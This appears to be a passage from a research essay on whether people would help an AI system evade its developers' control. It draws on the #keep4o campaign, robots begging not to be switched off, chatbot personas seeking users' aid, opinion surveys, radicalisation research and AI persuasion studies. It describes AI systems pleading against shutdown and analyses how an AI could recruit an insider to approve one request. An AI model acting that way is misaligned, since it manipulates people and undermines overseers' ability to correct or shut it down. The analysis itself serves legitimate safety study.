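The two readings are compatible. The humanitarian-aid reading explains why a user acts, and the spreading-pattern reading explains why so many users hear the same kind of appeal. But they suggest different remedies. Someone giving aid might stop if shown good evidence that the persona is not what it claims to be, whereas calling him the victim of a parasite would probably insult him. If the aid reading is right, kindness also does not protect people from being recruited, because the appeal gives a kind person a false belief about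 who needs help.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The largest public effort on behalf of a particular model began when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that the model spent 641 days in ChatGPT, the first 451 of them as the default. The protests therefore helped keep it available for about six more months, a much greater effect than James had.

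Users got GPT-4o restored through ordinary commercial pressure. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had said they needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. The campaign mainly took up its supporters' time and caused them distress. OpenAI kept full control throughout and withdrew the model again when it chose to.

Lai (2026), in *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Some users wrote as if a friend had died. One wrote that a companion named Rui would not be Rui on any other model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post publicly about a loss may exaggerate it.

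Much of the anger was about the users' own rights, and customers can object to losing a product without thinking that the product has been wronged. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The figure rose to 51.6% when users described the change as "forced" or used similar words, though there were only 31 such posts. They showed no statistically significant increase in expressions of grief compared with other posts.

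Wu's larger collection, which covers 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026, shows a similar pattern. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% wanted access to the model. About 12% made broader claims about rights and welfare, but that category combines the rights of humans, users and AI systems, so the share making demands on behalf of the AI was smaller. Only 3.5% asked for long-term preservation or independent use, for example by publishing the weights. These figures are provisional because a smaller version of GPT-4o sorted the posts, and Wu had not yet tested how reliably it classified demands.

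The campaign did oppose some safety measures. From September 2025, OpenAI could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to a model other than the one the user had chosen. In a press release, the #keep4o community called this silent rerouting an "operational hijack" and rejected descriptions of GPT-4o as emotionally dangerous. Of the posts in Wu's collection that made demands, 21% opposed rerouting or other changes to the model's behaviour. These users were openly asking OpenAI to loosen a control.

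The evidence that supporters of GPT-4o threatened OpenAI's staff is weak. TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's GPT-4o deprecation triggers user revolt* (2025), a second-hand summary of a show, stated in November that employees were receiving threatening messages, many of which looked AI-written. It named as its source Rune Kvist, who works for a different company, AIUC. The digest may have confused him with an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" and who had written four days earlier that GPT-4o was insufficiently aligned and that "I hope it dies soon". That post would certainly have attracted angry replies. No OpenAI employee appears to have publicly confirmed the threats, and any that users did send failed to prevent the model's retirement.

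A researcher quoted in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) considered even peaceful protest a safety problem, because a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Lopez thought GPT-4o's brief return might not have been luck, and warned that future models would know the tactic works. The campaign does not show that GPT-4o planned to win its users' support. OpenAI had made a chatbot that people liked talking to, and some defended it for that reason alone.

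### Robots that ask to stay on

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of an AI's plea from the effect of a long relationship. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) asked 85 people, nearly all students, to spend about ten minutes planning a week's activities with a small humanoid robot called Nao and answering its questions. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with others. A researcher secretly chose the robot's replies from a script.

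At the end, the experimenter told participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot then begged about half of them not to and said it was scared. Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. Those who switched it off hesitated for an average of 10 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one.

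Eight of the 14 people who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Others said they had a free choice, were curious what would happen, or were worried about doing something wrong. The robot's plea of two short sentences had more effect on whether people left it on than the ten minutes they had spent getting acquainted, and its friendliness during that time made no significant difference.

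The participants in the earlier study had permission to leave the robot on, so they were not defying anyone. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) used a stricter test in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*. They told 106 participants in advance to switch a robot off after working with it, and the robot then asked them not to. A third left it on. People were more likely to leave it on if they had positive attitudes to robots or if the request made them tense or uncomfortable.

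Small samples make both results imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 45% for the people who heard the plea in the first experiment, and about 25% to 42% for the second experiment. The robots and tasks also differed between the experiments, so the similar results do not show that an instruction has no effect.

Őrsi and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments. In 2007 Christoph Bartneck's team told participants that switching off a robot would erase its memory and personality. All of them switched it off, although they hesitated almost three times as long if the robot had been intelligent and agreeable. In 2019 Nicolas Spatola found that people who thought of mind and body as separate were more likely to switch off a protesting robot than people who thought of the mind as a kind of computation. A general belief about minds can therefore affect how someone responds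 to a robot's protest, even if they have never considered AI rights.

Some people interpret a shutdown as a death even when the robot doesn't plead to stay on. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *"It was Tragic"*, had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm appeared to watch, and then asked them to turn it off. When the motors cut out at once, as they normally do, most participants described the arm as having died. When it first folded itself up slowly, most said it had gone to sleep. Feeling that a robot has died doesn't show that someone would refuse to switch it off, and none of these experiments asked anyone to risk a job or a prison sentence by refusing.

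### Beliefs that come from the AI

The cases suggest that a person who holds no successionist or pro-rights views can still come to act on an AI's behalf after it describes itself as conscious, afraid or imprisoned. The AI can also supply the plan, as ChatGPT did when it advised James about his computer and praised the story he told his wife.

An AI can supply a version of successionist doctrine. Lopez found documents by spiral personas arguing that present civilisation needed a successor, with protocols for bringing one about. Lopez thought these attempts silly, but a user who posted such a document could be promoting succession without having read Moravec or Sutton.

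This can happen without the AI intending it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a professor at MIT, told CNN that developers train chatbots to give answers that people judge to be good. A user who hopes the chatbot is alive may prefer an answer that says it is. A misaligned system seeking helpers could deliberately give such answers, but none of these cases shows one doing so.

Users also help persuade themselves. James had thought about AI sentience before ChatGPT's memory surprised him, and many of the users Lopez studied began with a prompt meant to awaken something. The critique of Lopez describes the user and the persona as writing a flattering story together. That seems more accurate than saying that the AI alone produced the belief, and it suggests that most people will not be moved by such a story.

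But a chatbot can have so many users that even a rare effect matters. Lopez put ChatGPT's daily users in 2025 at 190 million. If one in a million of them came to share James's belief and acted on it, there would be 190 people like him. Nearly all would lack useful access, as he did. An employee of an AI company who came to the same belief might have that access, and looking for members of known movements would not identify that employee in advance.

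Beliefs formed in this way can also collapse quickly. James began to doubt his halfway through a newspaper article, and Brooks's lasted about three weeks. According to Lopez, such beliefs most often ended because of a lie too blatant to accept. An AI could not rely on these helpers to keep its computers running for years, but a few weeks of conviction would be more than enough if it needed one person to approve one request.

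### Attachment, delusion and considered doctrine

People attached to an AI want to keep a particular companion. People with a delusion hold a false belief against the evidence, as James did when he believed he could free a digital god. People with a considered doctrine have reached a general view by argument and would apply it to AI systems they have never spoken to.

These motives lead to different kinds of help. The #keep4o campaigners included many attached users, as well as customers who had lost a useful tool. Lai found that the attached users saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's service, so they put pressure on the company instead of trying to move the companion elsewhere. James believed the AI could leave, so he bought it a computer. Continued access to an old model would satisfy many attached users, but not someone who thinks using the model at all is slavery.

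Attachment and delusion can also overlap. The Human Line Project, a support group that Brooks helps to lead, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. The spiral cases include lovers, mystics, people in psychosis and people who just found the personas interesting. It is hard to tell from public posts which of these motives led a particular user to act. The students who spared the robot fit none of the three descriptions well, since most of them acted out of momentary pity or respect for its wishes.

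None of these cases shows someone breaking a company's controls because of successionist or accelerationist beliefs. Lopez comes closest to acting on a considered view about AI. Lopez estimated that people had started 15.8 billion GPT-4o chats between April and early August 2025, and reasoned that if the persona in each chat counted for even 0.01% of a person, together they would matter as much as 1.58 million people. The critique calls this the worst paragraph in the essay, because the same multiplication would make microwaves moral patients if there were enough of them.

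Lopez began archiving saved descriptions of personas in encrypted form, and offered to run some of them in a community of their own if there was money for it. This didn't break any company's controls, and Lopez announced it publicly. In the same essay, Lopez urged AI companies to get better at preventing harmful personas and to remove spiral writings from the training data for new models.

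## How many people hold these views

Many Americans think a sentient AI should have legal rights, but far more would prefer that nobody build one. Successionists are harder to count because no published poll appears to have asked a representative sample whether AI should replace humanity, and the usual estimate of how many AI professionals hold this view comes from one researcher's memory of his conversations. Researchers have asked experts how fast AI should advance, and the answers give a rough idea of how many experts share the accelerationists' main demand.

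### The US public on sentient AI

The best evidence on the public comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, a series of polls of US adults that began in 2021. The Sentience Institute, which runs it, compared the 2021 results with predictions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Between 30 and 47 forecasters answered each question:

| Question or statement | Median forecast | Result |
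|---|---|---|
| "Do you think it could ever be possible for robots/AIs to be sentient?" | 38.6% | 34.8% said yes |
| "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs." | 24.4% | 57.7% agreed |
| "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs." | 14.8% | 37.2% agreed |

Support for both the ban and rights for sentient AIs was more than double what the forecasters expected. Slightly more people supported these rights than thought sentient AIs could ever exist, so some supporters must have been answering about a purely hypothetical being.

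Two more rounds followed in 2023, bringing the total to 3,500 responses. By then 20% of US adults thought some AI was already sentient, and the median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in five years. Most (71%) agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only 38% supported legal rights for them. A majority also supported bans on sentient AI (69%) and on AI smarter than humans (63%). Support for rights had barely moved since 2021, while support for a ban had risen by about 11 points, though differences in how the question was asked may explain part of the rise.

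The Sentience Institute's polls found more support for a ban than for rights. Brakel lists the institute among the organisations that have promoted legal personhood for AI, so if its polls are biased, they might be expected to overstate sympathy for AI.

Someone can consistently support both a ban on creating sentient AI and rights for any sentient AI that exists, just as someone can oppose human cloning and still think a cloned child should have the same rights as any other child. Concern for AI systems is also a good reason to want a ban, because a ban would prevent the creation of AIs that could suffer.

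Some people must hold both views. If the 2023 figures are right for the whole population, the share who support both is at least

38% + 69% − 100% = 7%,

and it could be as high as 38%. The 2021 figures add up to less than 100%, so at that time the two groups might not have overlapped at all. Anyone in the overlap might feel sorry for an AI that seemed sentient, but would also want tighter control over what companies build.

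The 38% is also a poor guide to how many people hold the more radical views about AI rights. "Legal rights" could mean anything from a law against cruelty to a vote, and most Americans polled on legal personhood for AI oppose it. People also tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, which may inflate support for both rights and a ban.

The Sentience Institute continued its survey series in November and December 2024, questioning 1,099 people recruited by the polling company Ipsos and 1,510 from Prolific, an online platform, partly to see whether the two samples gave different answers. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions another wave in 2025 but gives no results from it. The 2023 figures predate GPT-4o, the spiral personas and the escapes of 2026. Those events could have made people more sympathetic to AI systems, more afraid of them, or both.

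### Shutdown and replacement

An undated survey asked 65 students at Vanderbilt University to rate the statement "It is immoral to shut down a non-hostile conscious AI." About 28% agreed (18 students, 8 of them strongly), about half disagreed (33) and the other 14 were undecided. These counts are calculated from the published percentages.

About 46% of the students thought it immoral to force a conscious AI to work against its will, and 23% thought a demonstrably conscious AI should have the same rights as humans. Many apparently considered forced labour worse than shutdown, although shutdown seems worse if one thinks of it as death.

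These results are weak evidence of what the public believes. The 65 students all attended one university, about half were liberals, and about half were not religious. Even if they had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 28% would run from about 18% to 40%. Ten of the 34 liberals, 7 of the 21 moderates and 1 of the 7 conservatives agreed that shutdown was immoral, but these groups are too small to compare.

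The wording also favours the AI by stipulating that the system is conscious and not hostile, the two facts that would be hardest to establish about a real system. Someone who calls a shutdown immoral may still carry it out, or object to it openly.

The AIMS question about AI smarter than humans is the closest thing to a public poll on succession. The 63% who wanted to ban such systems would presumably also oppose handing the future to one. The other 37% include people with no opinion and people who want more capable AI for practical uses such as curing diseases or accounting, so they can't all be counted as successionists.

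### Where the 5 to 10% figure comes from

People sometimes estimate that 5 to 10% of AI professionals would accept replacement by AI. The figure apparently comes from Andrew Critch's recollection of conversations with people in the field; Critch is the researcher who named successionism. A reader also cited it, without a source, in a comment on Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?*, but the essay itself doesn't include it.

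In 2024, Critch gave a wider range, estimating that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, felt "okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals". He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom had told him that humanity probably didn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

He also expected 1 to 10% of all humans to tolerate an economy that gradually stops serving people. This forecast of the public's future behaviour is easy to confuse with his estimate of developers' current views because the ranges are nearly the same.

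His estimate is for a broader group than the successionists who want a worthy successor. Critch listed six attitudes that can lead someone to accept human extinction:

- caring more about one's own goals or group than about humanity
- short-sightedness
- hatred of humanity
- willingness to sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future
- romantic love for an AI
- seeing AI systems as humanity's children

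An executive who would risk everyone's life for money could count as holding these views, even though he does not want AI systems to rule and would not help free one.

The way Critch met these people matters more than how many he met. Suppose that people who accept replacement are three times as likely as others to discuss the subject with him. If their true share of the field is *p*, their share of his conversations will be

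3p / (1 + 2p),

so a true share of 3.6% would look like 10%. The error could also go the other way. If embarrassment made them half as likely to tell him, a true share of about 18% would look like 10%. He also had no fixed question, and a remark made late in an argument about extinction may be bravado or a thought experiment.

Critch has a theory that depends on people with these views. He estimated a 35% chance that humanity loses control of an early, very capable AI and dies out as a result, and a further 50% chance of a slower extinction in which people willingly hand the economy to machines. His recollection may still be accurate, but his theory is a reason to want an independent count of how many people hold these views.

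Critch's estimate is good evidence that some AI developers accept human extinction, and that a well-connected researcher can meet several of them. It can't show whether they make up 1% or 10% of any particular company, or whether their numbers are growing. One reader of the essay containing the estimate, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, replied by pointing out that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power, and concluded that the harder problem would be getting them to agree that extinction was coming. This is a fair answer to Critch's worry about the whole economy, where numbers and money count, but it is less reassuring about a laboratory in which one person can approve a change alone.

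### What surveys of researchers asked

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a June and July 2024 survey of people who had written papers on AI. 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. None of the reported results concerns whether AI should replace humanity.

Their best-known result comes from the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk, while 10.6% were about malicious use. Most of the researchers who gave other answers probably consider extinction unlikely or remote, so their answers don't show that they would accept it. A successionist who expected AI to replace people, and didn't mind, would also have named some other worry, so the question cannot distinguish people who doubt that extinction will happen from people who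 would welcome it.

About 51% of the survey's respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and they were much more likely than the rest to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Only 1% of respondents were most worried that progress might slow down. Most wanted advanced models to be open source, which many accelerationists also demand, but many academics have wanted open research without knowing about e/acc.

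*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a much smaller survey of 111 experts, most of them academics. It covers speed and moral status, but also has no results on replacement. Asked when people should build AI that is better at research than the best human scientists, 23% chose as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. Those who chose "as fast as possible" share the accelerationists' main demand, and they made up 36% of the 18 respondents from industry.

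Among Field's experts, 57% agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients whose welfare people should care about, and 21% disagreed. The statement is easy to accept because it includes future AIs and uses the word "may", so agreeing with it does not commit anyone to rights for current systems.

The experts who agreed most strongly were no keener on speed than the others (the correlation was −0.04), and they were somewhat less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. Average agreement was highest among safety researchers, at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.2 for people in industry. There were only about ten safety researchers, so that difference is uncertain. Still, the people most open to AI welfare may include those who work hardest on keeping AI under control, which is a reason not to treat the three beliefs in this field as one camp.

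Both surveys had low response rates, about 8% for O'Donovan and colleagues and 10% for Field, and neither could show what staff at the leading companies believe. A better survey would ask those staff anonymously whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, first without humanity's consent and then with it. Many people might say yes only if humanity consented, and they would have no reason to help an AI secretly.

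### Cosmists, Terrans and cheerful apocalyptics

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expected successionist beliefs to become very common. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that humanity would divide over whether to build "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than people. "Cosmists" would want to build them even at the risk of human extinction, and "Terrans" would be ready to fight to stop them. He thought the dispute could end in a war that killed billions. He used to ask his lecture audiences to vote for one side, and by his account they often split roughly in half.

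A show of hands after a lecture by de Garis is a poor measure of opinion. His audiences had chosen to hear about godlike machines, and he had just spent an hour making the idea vivid. The vote also offered only two options, Cosmist or Terran. When Field gave experts four choices about timing, 70% picked one of the two moderate answers, "soon" or "eventually". Most of them probably want to build advanced AI slowly and keep humanity alive, but de Garis's vote would have made them pick a side.

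Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, told David A. Price, who wrote about the "cheerful apocalyptics" for the Wall Street Journal, that few people think humanity should get out of AI's way, but that they are "positioned in stations of great influence". According to the extracts in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Lanier had heard such sentiments wherever AI researchers got together, including at dinners and parties. One such sentiment was that having children makes people too committed to the human species.

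Lanier's observations are consistent with each other, since a few people can bring up an idea at many dinners. They also fit the lower part of Critch's range. But both men reported impressions from their own social circles, and both dislike the view they described.

The claim about influence is easier to check, because some of the believers, such as Larry Page and Richard Sutton, are famous. But Landymore points out that Sutton doesn't run a large technology company or design its models. He uses his reputation to persuade people in public. An unknown engineer with permission to copy a model's weights would be far more able than Sutton to help an AI escape. Lanier's judgement is a reason to take successionist ideas seriously, but it doesn't show that successionists have access to anything an AI needs.

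### Why successionism might spread

Jan Kulveit, who opposes successionism, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that the belief could spread whether or not it is true, because it relieves a painful conflict. Most people who build advanced AI want to think of themselves as good, but they also know the argument that it could end badly for humanity. The more seriously they take the danger, the harder it is to see themselves that way while making the technology more powerful.

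Kulveit adds other sources of discomfort. People grieve at the thought that machines will make their skills obsolete, dread extinction, and want to be on the winning side of history. They have also learned from the past few centuries that technology usually makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI might kill them.

An idea that removes these tensions has an advantage over one that doesn't, and successionism can remove nearly all of them at once. An engineer who believes AI systems are humanity's worthy heirs can see himself as a proud parent, think he is on the right side of history, and still regard a future without people as good. No one has to design such a doctrine. People combine and repeat old ideas, such as guilt about the environment and opposition to prejudice, and the combinations that make them feel better survive.

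Kulveit also thinks AI systems can now spread these ideas themselves. A chatbot persona that claims to be conscious may get more help from users, and so last longer, than one that does not. But companies train their models to seem harmless, so he expects the models to promote mild ideas about partnership with AI more often than open calls to replace humanity.

He does not claim that successionism is the usual result. People who build AI can also tell themselves that the risk is low, that it is better for good people to build it first, or that they can make it safer from the inside. Field's survey suggests that the first belief is common. The experts who wanted AI sooner tended to see it as a controllable tool and to think that people overstate the risks. People who believe this have little discomfort to relieve, so they don't need to accept extinction to feel better about their work.

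One reader who replied to Kulveit objected that he had psychoanalysed his opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar essay about people who worry about AI safety. The objection is partly right. Belonging to a small group that sees a danger everyone else has missed can also make a person feel heroic. Explaining why a belief is comforting gives no evidence that it is false, and Kulveit says he is setting aside whether it is true. Another reader thought the essay was a brilliant account of how someone in the industry could come to want humanity replaced.

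Researchers could test this theory. Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest near the arrival of human-level AI and among people socially close to those developing it. Successionism should then be more common at the leading AI companies than among other programmers, and it should become more common as AI improves.

A difference between companies would not show that Kulveit is right, because successionists may be more eager to work on AI. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to survey the same employees before they joined a company and again a few years later. If Kulveit is right, some would adopt the belief after they started the work. It should also appear mainly among those who think the work is dangerous, since the others have less to explain away, and people who leave for an ordinary job should find it less attractive after a while. Nobody appears to have done such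 a study, so the theory is plausible but untested, and the size of the group it describes is unknown.

### Public hostility in 2026

Outside the industry, opinion has moved against AI. Fortune (2026) noted that Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup all found that Americans turned against data centres in February and March 2026. Until then the public had been divided about evenly three ways, and afterwards a majority was opposed. A Reuters/Ipsos poll later in the year found that 64% thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing.

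Much of this opposition is about money. In the same poll, 77% were worried about higher electricity prices, and people can oppose a data centre for raising their bills without having any opinion about machine consciousness. The public argument about extinction came in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people learned that leading AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction.

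A hostile public is unlikely to accept the claim that humanity should make way for AI, but the same hostility could make successionism more appealing to people inside AI companies. If Kulveit is right about the discomfort of building AI, it should get worse when neighbours and relatives start asking an engineer why he is doing it. He might then turn to successionism, but he could also quit, as Coxon did, or demand a slower pace, as the employees who signed "Pacing The Frontier" did. Those responses are public and easier to count than a private change of belief, so the visible reaction may understate how many employees become more sympathetic to successionism.

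The number of people who use AI as a companion is also a poor guide to how many people hold these beliefs. It measures attachment at most, and a teenager who talks to a chatbot every night because he is lonely may still want the government to ban smarter-than-human AI.

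## How many sympathisers would act

Even an exact count of successionists or AI-rights supporters would not show how many of them would break a rule to help an AI. Researchers do not appear to have asked them. The nearest research is on political radicalisation, where psychologists have compared the number of people who approve of illegal or violent acts with the number who commit them. This research, mostly on terrorism, helps to show how large the gap is between holding an opinion and acting on it, but it gives no reason to think that people with unusual views about AI are violent.

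### Two pyramids

McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, sort people into two separate pyramids, one for opinion and one for action. From the bottom up, the opinion pyramid consists of people who don't care about a cause, sympathisers, people who think violence for the cause is justified, and people who feel a personal moral duty to use it. The action pyramid consists of people who do nothing, activists who obey the law, radicals who break it, and terrorists who attack civilians. People can skip layers in either pyramid, and someone can be at the top of one and the bottom of the other.

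Most surveys about AI count people in the lower layers of the opinion pyramid. Someone who thinks a world of AI minds would be good is at most a sympathiser. The next layer up would be people who think it is right to help an AI secretly, and the top layer would be people who feel obliged to help one.

Most people, even in the upper layers, never act. At least 5% of Muslims in the US and Britain told pollsters that suicide bombing in defence of Islam is sometimes or often justified, which would be about 50,000 adults in each country. Perhaps hundreds were involved in jihadist violence. McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them.

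*QAnon* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2021) compares belief with action in two more groups. In repeated polls, about 3% of US Muslims, a projected 75,000 people, agreed that jihad was a personal moral obligation. Fewer than 100 US Muslims had links to terrorism between 2016 and 2018, or less than 1 in 750 of those who felt the obligation. In another poll, 17% of US adults, a projected 36 million people, accepted a central claim of the QAnon conspiracy theory, that Satan-worshipping elites who run a child sex ring are trying to control politics and the media. By late February 2021, seven weeks after the attack on the US Capitol, researchers had identified 56 QAnon followers who had committed an ideologically motivated crime, or about 1 for every 640,000 people who accepted the claim.

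The second rate is more than 800 times lower than the first, probably in part because one poll asked about a duty to act and the other asked only whether a claim was true. The first rate is also unreliable. One of the polls behind it surveyed only 211 people, so its 3% was six or seven respondents, and some of them may have understood jihad as a spiritual struggle.

Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, reviewed 127 studies and also put the share of radicalised people who turn to violence below 1%. They seem to rely on McCauley and Moskalenko for that figure, so it is not independent confirmation. They also report that radical attitudes, intentions and behaviour are strongly correlated. These findings are compatible because most people who act may hold radical beliefs, even though very few people with those beliefs act on them.

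All these rates may underestimate how many sympathisers would help an AI. They count only people whom the authorities identified, mostly over short periods. Violence also requires overcoming a strong reluctance to hurt others, whereas an employee who grants a permission or keeps quiet about a warning doesn't have to hurt anyone directly. The rough calculation for the animal-rights movement, which included vandalism and threats, gave a rate of about a third of 1%.

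### What people say they would do

Intentions should predict action better than opinions do. *Measuring Political Mobilization* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2009) tested a questionnaire with eight statements. Four were about lawful activism, such as giving money to an organisation or travelling an hour to a rally. Four were about radicalism, such as joining a protest that might turn violent or attacking police who were beating members of one's own group. Most participants answered about a group they cared about, but Ukrainian students answered about their country and their political party.

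| Sample | Activist intentions | Radical intentions | Share of those with activist intentions who also had radical ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 US students | 66% | 12% | 17% |
| 146 Ukrainian students, about their country | 31% | 8% | 11% |
| 429 US adults | 31% | 7% | 16% |

Among the US adults, 49% had been activists in the past. Only 12% of these activists, or 6% of all the adults, had also done something radical, and no one else had. An employer who treated campaigners for AI rights as likely rule-breakers would therefore be wrong about most of them.

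The Ukrainian students who were ready to break the law for their country were usually ready to do so for their party too (the correlation was 0.81). Their lawful activism depended more on the cause (0.47). Some people may be more willing than others to break rules, whatever they believe in. But two of the four statements on the radicalism scale are about continuing to support an organisation that sometimes breaks the law or uses violence, so people can score as radical without planning to do anything illegal themselves.

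Far more people also say they are willing to use violence than actually use it. Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, surveyed 8,248 US adults. They found that 35.6% thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims, but only 2.7% were very or completely willing to damage property themselves, and 1.8% to kill someone. According to *Support for authoritarianism and use of force*, which uses the same survey, about 7.1 million adults were very or completely willing to use violence to oppose the government's enforcement of its policies. Far fewer people did so. The question asked people to imagine a situation in which they already thought violence was justified, and when so few people say they are willing, careless answers can make up a large share of the total.

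*Militancy in the military* reports a similar survey, which found no significant difference in willingness to act between people who had served in the military, and so had useful training, and people who had not.

### What makes action more likely

Moral conviction matters, but its form seems to matter more than its subject. Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, questioned 10,407 people in 40 countries and compared 12 factors that earlier research had linked to willingness to use violence for a cause. Three stood out:

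- finding moral justifications for violence
- an obsessive commitment that is hard to put down even when it conflicts with the rest of a person's life
- a belief that one's group suffers discrimination

Once the researchers took these factors into account, knowing which group a person supported added little. The first two factors were also clearly linked to violent intentions among 80 imprisoned jihadists in Spain. By this account, an employee with mild successionist views and a consuming attachment to one model would be a greater concern than a calm person who fully accepts successionism. But Bélanger and colleagues questioned each person only once, so they cannot show what causes what. Someone may decide to act first and look for a justification afterwards.

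Personal ties can matter more than belief. McCauley and Moskalenko describe Marc Sageman's study of 172 jihadists, which found that links to family and friends were key to understanding how they came to act. Some people join because they love someone who is already involved, and adopt the ideas later or not at all. A chatbot user may have such a tie to the AI itself. Many users, for example, saw their relationship with a spiral persona as a romance.

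A specific request or opportunity can lead someone to act on a long-held opinion. Humam al-Balawi wrote in support of jihad online for months but did nothing more until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He later carried out a suicide attack on a CIA base in Afghanistan. An employee may likewise sympathise with AI systems for years but not have to decide whether to help one until it asks for something he can provide.

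A sense of emergency can have the same effect. Clayton Waagner, who sent anthrax threats to abortion clinics across the US, decided to act while holding his stillborn granddaughter and thinking of aborted fetuses. McCauley and Moskalenko see him as a rare type of lone attacker who is otherwise normal and sociable but feels unusual sympathy for those he regards as victims. The planned deletion of a model could have a similar effect on someone who believes the model is conscious, especially if the deletion is scheduled for a known date. These are only two cases, and the researchers chose them because both men acted. Nobody knows how many people had similar experiences and did nothing.

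Finally, people are more likely to act when they think they have little to lose. A small favour that looks like ordinary work takes much less courage than an open theft, and someone who has done one favour may find the next easier. McCauley and Moskalenko call this gradual route to violence a "slippery slope".

### What holds people back

Fear of punishment is the most obvious restraint. An AI company's employee could lose a well-paid career and perhaps go to prison. But the threat works only if he expects to get caught, and it is weaker for someone who thinks a life is at stake.

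A sympathiser may also doubt that this particular AI deserves his help. Anyone who wants only a worthy successor to humanity has reason to doubt this. Unlike fear of being caught, the doubt remains even when he is sure nobody will find out. It also restrains the most principled believers, who might be the hardest to frighten.

Lawful alternatives can draw sympathisers away from illegal ones. In the 2009 study, Moskalenko and McCauley noted that peaceful groups may compete with violent ones for members instead of supplying them with recruits. Hizb ut-Tahrir, their example, shared al-Qaeda's long-term aims but not its violent methods. They warned that banning a group for radical ideas alone could seem unjust and push more people from activism into radicalism. An AI-rights organisation, or a welfare team inside a company, could give a worried employee something useful to do within the rules.

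People's beliefs about what others think may also affect whether they act. McCauley and Moskalenko (2026), in *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, call for more attention to perceptions of mass opinion, which can encourage or discourage violence. An engineer who expects his colleagues to be appalled has one more reason not to help an AI system. If he thinks they secretly agree with him, he loses that reason, even if he is wrong.

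### What an AI could change by persuasion

An AI could try to change most of these motives and restraints through conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a set of experiments with UK adults published in 2025, found that talking with GPT-4o changed political views 41% more than reading a message it had written, and talking with GPT-4.5 changed them 52% more. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

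By 2026 AI systems could out-argue experts in text. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours on average and competed for cash prizes. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while AI shifted them by about 13. Coaching did not close the gap, but limiting the AI to messages of human length at human speed did. The AI's main advantage therefore seems to be that it can supply a lot of information quickly.

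*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 UK adults, on whether AI models could get people to act, which is different from changing their minds. The models tried to persuade participants to put their own names and email addresses to real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the first experiment, these participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who chatted with an AI about something neutral. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely.

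The approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 conditions of the first experiment, the correlation between an approach's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing was only 0.05. In the second, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The models mainly changed the attitudes of people who had not supported the petition and the behaviour of people who already had.

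An AI looking for help might therefore get more of it by asking an existing sympathiser for something specific than by trying to convert people. If so, the number of existing sympathisers would matter more than the AI's skill in philosophical argument.

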